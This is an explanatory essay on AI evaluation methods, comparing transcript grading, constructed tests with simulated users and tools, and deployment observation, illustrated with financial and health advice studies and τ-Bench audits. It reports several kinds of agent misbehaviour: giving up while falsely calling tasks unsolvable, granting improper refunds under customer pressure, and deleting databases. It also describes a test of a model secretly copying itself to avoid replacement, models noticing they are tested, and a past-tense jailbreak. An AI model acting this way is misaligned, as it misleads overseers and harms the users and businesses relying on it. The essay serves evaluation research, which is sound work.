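# When AI evaluators must observe a model in its deployment setting, and when transcripts are enough

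## What evaluators see in a transcript and what they see in deployment

AI evaluators at the companies that build the models, government institutes and universities test and observe AI models to find out what they can do, how they tend to behave and what harm follows. They learn much of this by reading prompts, replies, and logs of the steps taken by AI agents (models that act through software tools as well as answering). Reading works well for identifying some harms. If a model writes usable instructions for making a nerve gas, the problem is visible in the text, whoever asked. Other harms depend on who received the reply, through what product, and what that person did next.

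In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked a leading language model whether to invest a small inheritance or save it for future expenses. The model suggested putting the full amount in a high-yield savings account or money market fund while deciding, then building an emergency fund, then paying off any debt above roughly 7–8% interest, and finally investing the rest in index funds. A second language model, acting as judge and given no information about the asker, rated the advice 5 out of 7, "safe". The researchers then gave the judge a profile of James, a 42-year-old single father of two who earns $18,000 a year from irregular gig work and has no savings and $3,500 of credit card debt. The score fell to 2 or 3 in both cases the study works through in detail, including this one. James's card charges over 20% interest and the savings account pays about 4%, so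 every $1,000 he puts in savings instead of paying off the card costs him at least $160 a year. The same advice would do little or no harm to another household profiled in the study, which has $185,000 of income, $85,000 in savings and no card debt.

The harm in this case is less certain than the scores suggest. The reply did tell James to clear expensive debt, but one step later, so the harm depends on whether he reads on and acts on it, which nobody can check because he is invented. The study's other worked case is clearer. A 17-year-old recovering from anorexia gets a weight-loss plan that tells her to eat less and weigh herself once or twice a week, with a caution about disordered eating at the very end.

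### What a transcript holds and what it leaves out

A transcript is the stored record of an interaction. It contains the user's messages, the model's replies and, where the operator keeps them, the model's tool calls and written reasoning. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, an agent's transcript typically includes the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. This often gives evaluators more evidence than a test score does. Staff at the institute analysed 6,390 transcripts of agents, built on nine models, attempting 71 hacking exercises. They found that one agent had refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, which evaluators would have mistaken for lack of skill if they had seen only its pass rate.

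A transcript usually leaves out the user's circumstances unless the user mentions them. It also ends when the conversation does, so it doesn't show whether someone moved the money, took the pill or can still solve the homework problem a month later. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term *temporal collapse* for one resulting mistake, treating short-term or AI-assisted performance as lasting ability.

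A transcript also omits the state of outside systems, or includes it only as the agent reports it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the *outcome*, the final state of the environment. In its example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A transcript also contains nothing from people who took no part in the conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that many potential harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of fabricated intimate images.

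Much of this missing information is about the deployment setting, which includes the product, users, tools, data and institutions around a released or internally used model. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around it (the system prompt, memory, retrieval, interface and tools), and C is the context (who uses it, for what task, and who oversees it). They imagine two clinical products built on the same model. Product A passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. Product B makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medications and allergies, and withholds a recommendation until it has them. Because both products use the same weights, no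 test of the model alone can distinguish them.

A context-dependent harm is one that the same model output causes in some circumstances and not in others. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), which introduces the U-SafeBench benchmark, uses a narrower idea, that of a reply that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group of users. The wider definition also covers circumstances unrelated to the user's traits. For example, a wrong dose does more damage in a product where no pharmacist checks it.

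### Where the behaviour took place, and how the evaluator sees it

Arguments about whether transcripts are enough tend to treat two questions as one. The first is where the behaviour took place. In a constructed test, the evaluator made up the prompts, users or tools. In a replay, real people wrote the opening of the conversation and a new model writes the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes the version OpenAI uses. In live use, real people get the model's replies and can act on them.

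How the evaluator sees the behaviour is a separate question. They may see it through the record alone, through the record plus facts from elsewhere, or through direct access to the users or systems concerned. Any answer to one question can go with any answer to the other, as the table shows. Examples with an asterisk are hypothetical.

| Setting | Record alone | Record with added context | Direct access to users or systems |
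|---|---|---|---|
| **Constructed** | Staff analyse logs of agents attempting hacking exercises (AI Security Institute) | A judge reads the inheritance advice beside James's profile (Kempermann and colleagues) | A script checks a shop's back-end system to confirm that the agent placed an order (Anthropic) |
| **Replayed** | Graders label a new model's reply to an old conversation (Williams and colleagues) | A grader reads that reply beside facts the original user agreed to share* | Evaluators restore a copy of a user's files, let the new model work on them and inspect the result* |
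| **Live** | The same graders label real traffic after release (Williams and colleagues) | A clinician reads a patient's chat beside the medical chart* | A field test measures the system's effects where people use it for real (Bengio and colleagues) |

The bottom left cell causes most of the confusion. Production traffic, the conversations and agent runs that real users generate, is live behaviour, but an evaluator who reads it sees only a record of that behaviour. The users, stakes and tools were real, but the log still leaves out facts such as the user's bank balance, just as a laboratory transcript would. A developer that reports monitoring deployment may mean only that it reads these records.

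In the opposite corner of the table, a script that inspects a shop's system observes the outcome directly, but no customer wanted the order. Replay is also limited because the regenerated reply never reaches the original user, so there are no consequences to observe. Embedded assessments, which give outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer, can open up more columns of the table, but they don't change which row a piece of evidence belongs to.

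### The harm rate, term by term

Each method of evaluation supplies part of what an evaluator needs for estimating how often a model does harm. Written out, the rate per interaction is

harm rate = Σ_c P(c) × Σ_b P(b | c) × P(harm | b, c)

Here c is a context (this kind of user, in this product, with these tools) and b is a behaviour of the model. The context share, P(c), is the share of interactions that happen in context c. The behaviour rate, P(b | c), is how often the model shows behaviour b in that context, and the harm probability, P(harm | b, c), is the chance that harm follows when it does. Multiplying the behaviour rate by the harm probability and adding up over behaviours gives the chance of harm in one context. Weighting that by the context share and adding up over contexts gives the overall chance of harm.

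A hypothetical example shows why the split matters. Suppose 10% of the people who ask about an inheritance have high-interest credit card debt. The model can't tell who they are, so it recommends setting the money aside in half its replies to each group. That advice harms 40% of the people in debt who receive it and 1% of the others who do, and no other reply causes harm. The harm rate is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.90 × 0.5 × 0.01, or about 2.5%. If the product then becomes popular among people in debt and their share doubles to 20%, the harm rate rises to 4.4%, even though the model is unchanged and a grader would find the same share of replies recommending that the money be set aside.

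The nearest published precedent leaves out the probability of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Its example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, and WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests, which made up 0.05% of traffic, and 84.8% of sexual requests, which made up 5.93%. By the formula, the model would fail to refuse a self-harm request in about 1 query in 90,000 and a sexual request in about 1 in 110. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs.) The rate for sexual content is roughly 800 times higher, but the difference in refusals accounts for a factor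 of only seven. The rest comes from how common each kind of request is, which no refusal benchmark measures. Even these rates count requests that got through rather than the harm that followed, and Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score need not halve actual harm.

Constructed tests estimate the behaviour rate in contexts that the evaluator chose, so they provide no information about the context share. Records of real use do provide that information, to the extent that users reveal their situation, and they also give the behaviour rate of the model already in service. Replay estimates the behaviour rate of an unreleased model, averaged over real contexts. The graders in Williams and colleagues label the final reply for misbehaviour, so estimating harm would require one more factor.

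The harm probability is the hardest of the three factors to measure. A grader who has the user's profile can estimate it, as the judge did for James, but that is a prediction by someone who never met him. Studies with recruited participants can measure it for some harms, but only for those participants and tasks. A field study, which follows real users as they use a system for their own purposes, can in principle measure all three factors in one place over one period. A staged release gives a new model to a small share of users first, so evaluators can compare total harm between people who have the model and people who don't yet, but this usually doesn't show which factor caused the difference.

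The formula gives a ruinous loss and a trivial one the same weight unless the evaluator defines harm by level of severity, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues distinguish severity levels. Some harms build up over months of conversations, or arise because thousands of people got the same advice, so assigning them to single interactions is artificial. The factors also affect one another. People bring different questions to a better model, so a release can change the context shares that the evaluator measured beforehand.

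### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world. Their report synthesizes other studies, with guidance from more than 100 experts, so the strength of the claim depends on those studies. One cause of the gap is that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because a model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Another is that models can fail in more ways than any test suite can cover in advance. For example, researchers have got past safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

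Their most relevant claim for transcripts is that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. Understanding the risk, they write, "requires examining real deployments", including how different users interact with the system and what consequences result. They cite two studies. In one, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In the other, from a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still produced clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

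Bengio and colleagues infer from the warm models that some harms surface only during deployment, which seems too strong. Researchers trained those models and caught the errors in an experiment, so a better-chosen test found what the standard benchmarks had missed. The medical study does come from real use, but as the report describes it, the finding is about responses, not how many patients acted on them or with what result. Both studies are good evidence against relying on benchmark scores, but they don't show how much an evaluator could have learned by carefully reading the right transcripts.

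External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) says simulated scenarios must be realistic enough that a model's behaviour in them indicates its behaviour in similar deployment situations. A scenario can fail this requirement if the model recognises that it is being tested and acts on that. This is one reason the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam remarks on being tested during its developers' evaluations with how often it does so in deployment traffic. External validity can also hold for one factor and fail for another. For example, a test might predict almost perfectly how often a behaviour occurs in production but give no useful information about who it harms.

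Vishwarupe and colleagues insist that evidence for a claim about deployment should come from the deployment level. They show that testing the bare model is not enough unless scaffolding and context are fixed or irrelevant. But an evaluator can build Product B in a laboratory and imitate at least some of its patients. Their own experiment worked in much this way. They ran three models under four scaffolds, and blinded coders scored the 180 resulting transcripts. A prompt meant to help users check the model's answers raised one model's score to the top of the scale and left another's unchanged. This interaction between scaffolding and model showed up in constructed transcripts.

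For any claim of harm, an evaluator has to work out which of the three factors the claim depends on and how precisely that factor needs to be known. The open question is when a record can supply that information, perhaps with some added context, and when someone has to observe the model among the people who use it.

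## Judging a transcript: what the grader needs to know

A grader is a person or model that reads a transcript and labels it as harmful or not. The label depends on how the evaluator defined the harm and on what the grader knows besides the text. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, the evaluation organisation METR and elsewhere describe a procedure for this work in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). They say much of their advice comes from informal experience, because few people have tested one way of grading against another.

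### Defining the harm and writing the rubric

The evaluator starts with a broad question, reads some transcripts by hand, and narrows the question to something a grader can point to in the text. For example, "Is this bad financial advice?" is too vague, so the evaluator might instead ask, "Does the reply tell someone with card debt at 20% interest to put money in savings before paying off the card?" A grader can answer that question only if they know about the debt.

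The purpose of the grading determines which mistakes matter. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of searching for cases where a coding agent deleted a database. These are rare and easy to confirm by hand, so false alarms do little harm and the evaluator should worry about the cases the grader misses. An evaluator estimating how often a behaviour occurs has to measure both false alarms and missed cases, since both distort the rate, and can then correct for them.

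The rubric is the written rule for assigning labels. Dubois and colleagues recommend defining every category, with examples that do and don't qualify, and adding an "other" category for cases nobody foresaw. They also ask a model grader to explain its reasoning before it gives a grade and to cite the relevant passage, because model graders sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. Some start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it.

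Their worked example concerns agents that refuse to attempt hacking exercises. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught only a few cases, because models refuse in many different words. The researchers then defined four categories, from an earnest attempt to persistent refusal, and had a language model apply them. Its labels matched a researcher's 99.0% of the time. In the results, the researchers noticed agents that gave up while claiming the exercise was unsolvable, which the rubric hadn't covered. They added this to the definition of indirect refusal and compared the grader with the same validation set again. That second comparison is weak evidence of the grader's accuracy, because a rubric adjusted to fit a set of examples tends to do well on them. Kirgis and colleagues advise setting aside transcripts that aren't used to refine the rubric.

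### Checking graders against people

To check a grader, the evaluator samples transcripts from every category, including ones the grader passed as harmless, and has people label them without seeing the grader's answers. One careful person is enough to label a factual matter, such as whether a tool call succeeded. Judging harm usually takes several people, because they will disagree. For *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three safety experts labelled each reply without seeing the rubric, the model's labels or one another's. The majority label became the reference, and the team reviewed disagreements only after all three had recorded their answers.

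Raw agreement makes a grader look good when most transcripts belong in one category, so evaluators often report Cohen's kappa as well:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model grader agreed with people nearly as often (86.7% of labels, κ = 0.71) as people agreed with each other (88.9%, κ = 0.76). Comparing the model with human graders in this way is more informative than κ alone. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers high-stakes professional questions, the best model graders reached only about 0.60, but two experts grading the same answers reached 0.59.

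Clinical safety seems to be harder to grade than accuracy. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of Indonesian questions about clinical nutrition, compared two model graders with human raters on 50 answers. For factual accuracy, GPT-4o-mini reached a κ of 0.71 with the raters' consensus, compared with 0.78 between raters. The raters didn't agree with each other on safety, and both models rated the answers substantially safer than the raters did. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) also found model graders more lenient. On 50 items, four of them gave credit for an appropriate response 14 to 32 percentage points more often than the stricter clinician did, though the difference was weaker against the most lenient clinician. Using more model graders didn't fix this, since they can agree with each other and all be wrong.

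In *SecRespond* (2026), by contrast, model graders and a security expert reached a κ of 0.94 when scoring how agents handled a computer network break-in. One plausible reason is that the log shows what the agent did to contain the attack, whereas the safety of a diet plan depends on the patient. But these studies used different tasks and graders, and *SecRespond* used only one expert, so it couldn't measure how much experts would disagree with each other.

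When people and the grader disagree, the evaluator should find out why before changing anything. Improving the rubric helps if a category is ambiguous, but not if one side knew something about the user that the other didn't.

### The same advice, graded with and without a profile

James's inheritance question comes from a larger experiment in which Kempermann and colleagues varied the information the grader had. They used language models to turn Reddit posts into general questions about money and health. They then selected 48 questions, six for each of eight themes such as debt, home buying, diet and caring for relatives. None contained personal details. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them.

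People who reported professional experience in finance or healthcare then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile listed 14 kinds of facts, including income, debt, family situation and health. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as low income, isolation and chronic illness. The researchers kept three profiles at each vulnerability level for each theme.

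OpenAI's o3 graded the replies, once without a profile and once for each client. It scored the likelihood of harm, its severity and the adequacy of the reply's safeguards, then combined them by a set of rules into an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). These are the mean scores:

| Advice | Model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
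|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health | GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

When the grader saw the client's profile, the score for highly vulnerable clients fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), whichever model had answered. Scores for clients of low vulnerability rose slightly, so grading without a profile had understated how safe the advice was for them. For clients of medium vulnerability, scores changed little in finance but fell by half a point to a point in health.

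### Putting the facts in the question

Real users often say something about themselves, and a model that knows about the card debt can give better advice. In their second study, Kempermann and colleagues therefore added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They chose the facts in two ways. For each theme, ten professionals ranked the facts by relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

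With five facts in the question, the profile-aware score for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4. The gap between the two grades narrowed but didn't close. With the facts in order of relevance, the gap in finance fell from 1.74 to 0.89 for Claude, from 1.88 to 0.71 for Gemini and from 1.86 to 0.75 for GPT-5, so roughly 40–50% of it remained. In health, it fell from 2.22 to 1.44 for Claude and from 2.14 to 1.32 for Gemini, so over 60% remained. GPT-5's gap in health also ended at 1.32.

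These percentages are hard to interpret. The grader without the profile still read the question, so it was no longer fully blind once the question contained five facts. The gap could shrink because the advice improved or because this grader scored it lower. The reported gap also seems to count differences in either direction. For Claude's financial advice to clients of medium vulnerability, it starts at 0.64, although the two mean scores in the table differ by only 0.26. A gap measured this way won't reach zero if the grader's scores vary between readings, so part of the remaining gap may be noise.

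Whether the professionals or the users had ranked the facts made no significant difference. But the two groups mostly picked the same facts, with an average overlap of 4.5 out of five in health and 3.75 in finance, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference.

*Safer for Whom?* (2026) reports a similar partial improvement for questions related to eating disorders. Adding a short biography of the user raised the replies' safety scores by six to eight points, on a longer scale. Qwen's replies with a biography still scored lower than GLM's or Gemma's without one, so for these questions the choice of model mattered more than what the user disclosed.

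### How much of the drop to believe

Both studies used invented clients who each asked a single question, and nobody acted on the answers. Kempermann and colleagues didn't validate o3's scores against human experts, which they call a fundamental limitation. If o3 is as lenient about safety as the graders in the medical comparisons, all the scores in the table are too high, though the difference between the two conditions could remain.

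A more specific problem is in the grader's instructions. As printed in the paper's appendix, the version with the profile lets the grader score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for users with strong resources. It also omits the other version's rule that low-risk replies with good safeguards get a 6 or 7. Scores for low and high vulnerability differ by 2.3 to 2.6 points, and the one-point adjustments alone could account for two of those points. It isn't clear how often o3 applied them, but the code and data are public, so someone could rerun the grader without these rules to find out.

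The direction of the result is still believable, because saving before he clears his card costs James money and regular weighing is a bad idea for someone recovering from anorexia, whatever score a grader gives. The size of the drop is much less certain.

### When an evaluator can supply the missing facts

Kempermann and colleagues conclude that evaluators need rich information about users. Their experiment supports this, but it doesn't show that anyone has to watch the user. Nobody observed James, and the grader changed its assessment after reading a short profile. An evaluator could get the same kind of information about real users by interviewing them, or from account data or medical records they agree to share.

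Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) tried a version of this in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, after a script on each person's machine had removed names and email addresses. One language model compiled a health profile from what each user had typed in earlier conversations, and another graded the health advice with and without that profile, using an adapted version of Kempermann and colleagues' instructions.

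Usable user profiles were available for 5,657 conversations. When the grader had the profile, about a quarter of the conversations it had rated low-risk without one became high-risk (a score of 3 or below), and 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones became low-risk. The high-risk share rose most for fitness and lifestyle advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points. The grader had rated this advice among the safest when it lacked details such as a person's ulcer or past surgery.

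This is better evidence than the invented clients provide, because the people, their questions and their disclosures were real. But the one-point rule for vulnerable users was still in the instructions, and the participants were paid volunteers from a crowdwork site. One of the researchers read 128 conversations that the grader had marked high-risk without seeing a profile, and found a concrete fault in each. That check couldn't reveal harmful replies the grader missed, and it didn't cover grades given with a profile. No clinician graded the replies, and the study has no data on anyone's health afterwards.

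Supplying context in this way works when the fact already existed at the time of the reply and somebody can report it or look it up, as with James's debt, a patient's medication or a user's age. The evaluator also has to know which facts to collect, which is easier in some areas than others. When Kempermann and colleagues asked professionals to rank facts by relevance, those advising on debt largely agreed (0.84 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1). Those advising on drinking, gambling and similar habits hardly agreed (0.15), so an evaluator in that area could compile a detailed profile and still leave out what matters.

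Other facts are out of reach because the people involved can't or won't report them. A person hiding a relapse from their family may also hide it from an interviewer, and those who refuse to share their records may be the ones most at risk. A third party harmed by a conversation may not know it took place.

No profile can include what the user does after the model replies, but the evaluator can sometimes find out later. With James's consent, his bank statements from the following months would show whether he paid off the card. They wouldn't show what he would have done without the advice. Estimating that requires a comparison with people who didn't get it.

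### What full logs show about agents

An agent's log contains some of the context that a chat transcript lacks, because it includes what the agent's tools found and changed. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should read these logs as well as count passes and failures. Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow the company's written policy. They examined 13 models using pass^5, the estimated chance that an agent completes a task correctly five times out of five.

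They began with tasks on which almost every agent failed, especially those on which the more capable agents did worse. Model graders then read the logs alongside the policy and answer key, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the scoring. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

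The two averages imply that agents scored under 2% on the tasks the researchers removed. Broken tasks would explain this, but the search had started from tasks with very low success rates, so wrongly removing a few that were merely difficult would also have raised the average. A team at Amazon checked the 50 tasks independently and agreed on 41. Of the model graders, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers judged faulty, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24. Graders like these can reduce how much people have to read, but about a third of the tasks they flagged were fine.

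The logs also showed behaviour that the scores did not. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the customer pushes the agent to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Kirgis and colleagues collect similar findings from other tests. Some agents charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount, and in one study of web agents, nearly 40% of successfully completed tasks involved a policy violation. A coding agent scores zero whether it fails through a typing error or by deleting a branch of the codebase.

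To recognise an improper refund, the grader needs the airline's policy, just as the grader of James's advice needed his profile. Kirgis and colleagues say such missing context is the most common obstacle to log analysis. An agent's instructions may come from the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's developer, and a log may record only some of them. A grader who hasn't seen them all can't tell a forbidden shortcut from a permitted one. The log may also omit the model's reasoning, where an intention often appears before any action.

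Even a complete log covers only what passed through the agent and its tools. It can show that the agent cancelled a booking, but not that the passenger then missed a funeral. Kirgis and colleagues expect agents that give in to simulated customers to fail badly with real ones, a reasonable but untested prediction. How much such an agent would cost an airline depends on how many real customers push for exceptions and how hard, which can't be learned from the logs of a constructed test.

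## Testing in constructed settings with simulated users and tools

τ-Bench, the customer-service benchmark whose airline tasks Kirgis and colleagues audited, is a useful example of a constructed test because two research teams have rerun it with people in place of its simulated customers. Their results show how much the choice of customer changes what an evaluator finds.

### Building the test

The evaluator starts with a scenario, which specifies who the user is, what they want and what makes the situation difficult. In τ-Bench this is a short written instruction, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle within certain limits. The system prompt contains the agent's instructions, in this case the company's policy. A language model plays the customer, following the scenario and writing messages one at a time as the agent replies. The agent's tools work on a database of invented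 customers and orders. When the conversation ends, a script grades the agent by comparing the database with the one correct final state and checking that the agent's replies contain any information the customer asked for.

Tools can be sandboxed or simulated. A sandboxed tool is working software that runs on an isolated copy of the data, so the evaluator can inspect what the agent changed. With a simulated tool, a language model writes what the real tool would have returned. This helps when copying the real service is impractical, but the evaluator has to check that the invented results are plausible and consistent with one another.

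Some evaluators describe a scenario to the model and ask what it would do, instead of simulating it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are poor evidence about agents. In one existing question they discuss, a model playing a babysitter must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. In their own example, an evaluator tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent in that position would receive an email announcing the new model and a folder of deployment instructions, along with a fire safety policy and chat messages about lunch. It would have to notice what these meant for it and then run the commands to copy itself, instead of answering yes or no.

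They concede that it is still an open empirical question whether answers predict actions. But an evaluator who can build the mock office doesn't need to settle it, because the test records what the agent does.

### Reaching rare and severe situations

Constructed tests are most useful for failures that ordinary use rarely produces. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it, and an evaluator would need about 30 million for a 95% chance. Past conversations also can't show what a model will do with a kind of tool it has never had.

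A constructed test can start at the point where the failure becomes possible. For example, the evaluator might give an agent access to a simulated customer database with no backup, and have a simulated user impatiently ask for more disk space. The evaluator can run this test a thousand times, then change one detail and run it again, without risking real customer data.

The resulting rate applies only to that situation. Suppose the agent deletes the database in 3% of runs. If a similar situation arises in one real agent run in 100,000, the agent would delete a database about three times in 10 million runs. The evaluator has to get the one-in-100,000 figure from another source. For some harms, the frequency hardly matters. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, recommends naming the failures that are unacceptable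 however well the system performs overall. If one of these appears, the developer has to fix it and the evaluator has to test again. One failed run is enough to show that such a failure is possible, but even a thousand clean runs don't rule it out.

### Matching the deployed system

The test imitates a real product, so the evaluator has to decide which parts of the product to copy. Singapore AISI advises accessing the system the way its users do, with the same guardrails and input and output filters. The test should also reproduce memory, including earlier sessions that could affect the reply. For example, if a user told a chatbot about their credit card debt last month, a version that remembers this might give better advice than one that doesn't.

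Simulated tools should return results in the same form as the real ones. The guidance also lists garbled results and tool failures among the risks to consider, so a test in which every tool works perfectly would leave out part of what the agent will face.

The guidance describes permissions as a risk because an agent may take unauthorised actions or gain access it shouldn't have. To test for this, the evaluator has to give the agent the permissions it would have in deployment. An agent with read-only access can't delete anything, even if it is inclined to, and one with administrator rights may fail in ways the real product would prevent.

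Simulated users need the same care. The guidance recommends a range of personas, requests that leave things unsaid, and malicious as well as ordinary users, and it suggests comparing the simulated users with real logs. It also recommends isolating the test from live systems, which can make the test less realistic if the agent can see the isolation. This advice is sensible but includes no measurements of which mismatches matter most, although such measurements now exist for simulated users.

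### Putting people in place of simulated customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent throughout their tests on τ-Bench's retail tasks. They first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the 115 tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. An evaluator could have reported either figure for the same agent. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks during training, so the difference may not reflect how well it plays a customer.

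They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had already run each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and they chose three tasks at each success rate from zero out of five to five out of five. This selection set the average success rate with the simulated customer at 50%, compared with 45.2% when people in the US played the customer.

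This small gap hides larger errors in both directions. On the tasks that the agent had never completed with the simulated customer, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with people in the US. On the tasks it had completed 60% of the time, it succeeded in only 39.0%. Seshadri and colleagues summarise these differences as a calibration error:

error = Σ_i w_i × |h_i − s_i|

Here h_i and s_i are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and w_i is the share of human attempts at that level. The error for US participants was 15.1 percentage points.

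Part of this probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that fails a task five times out of five may still have a true success rate of 10% or 20%, so it was likely to do somewhat better on the hardest tasks and worse on the easiest ones, whoever played the customer. That doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, but each level had only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of that drop.

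The size of the error also depended on who the participants were. These are the results for people aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in every country:

| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

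The differences in success between countries weren't statistically significant, but the difference between dialects in the US was. Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customer's average of 50% was about right for the white participants but more than 10 points too high for the Black participants. Among people over 55, the agent's success rate was 52.1% for white participants and 33.4% for Black participants, although there were only 22 Black participants in that group.

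The dialect difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. But the two groups differed in race as well as dialect, so the study can't show that the wording of their messages caused the difference.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 people, all 165 retail and airline tasks, and a newer agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models among the 31 simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. It did worse with four models trained specially to imitate people or play characters, which the researchers attributed to the models' difficulty in following the role-play instructions.

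They think the figures are higher because simulators are too cooperative. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% contained polite wording, compared with 15.3% of people's. A simulator tends to give its name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person may just say that they want to return something. When the agent gets something wrong, people are more likely to complain, while simulators tend to try another approach.

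This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't isolate the effect of cooperation. People's mistakes could also explain some of the gap. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some of these mistakes may come from the role-play, because participants can misread instructions that a real customer wouldn't need, such as which shoes to return.

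The Sim2Real study also asked its participants whether the agent had succeeded. They said yes in 70.6% of the conversations that the grading script had marked as failures. Audits have found faults in this version of τ-Bench, so the script was probably wrong in some cases. In others the participant may have been wrong, since a customer can't see that the agent has entered the wrong item in the database. An evaluator who wants to know about harm would need to check both the script's grade and the participant's answer.

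Both studies' findings suggest how a simulator could hide harm, though neither study measured harm. An agent that grants improper refunds under pressure will look safer than it is if the simulated customers give up politely, and so will an agent that acts on misunderstandings if the customers are always clear. The evaluator can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the error changes with the task and the user.

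### Checking the simulator

One way to choose a simulator is to score how closely it resembles people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour, one compares success rates, and one compares the ratings that users give the agent afterwards. For most features of behaviour, the score is

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the feature's rate among simulated users and H its rate among people. GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The best simulator had an overall index of 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another reached 92.7. All six parts count equally, so a simulator can do well overall and still differ from people in the one respect that matters for a given harm. The researchers recommend reporting the parts separately.

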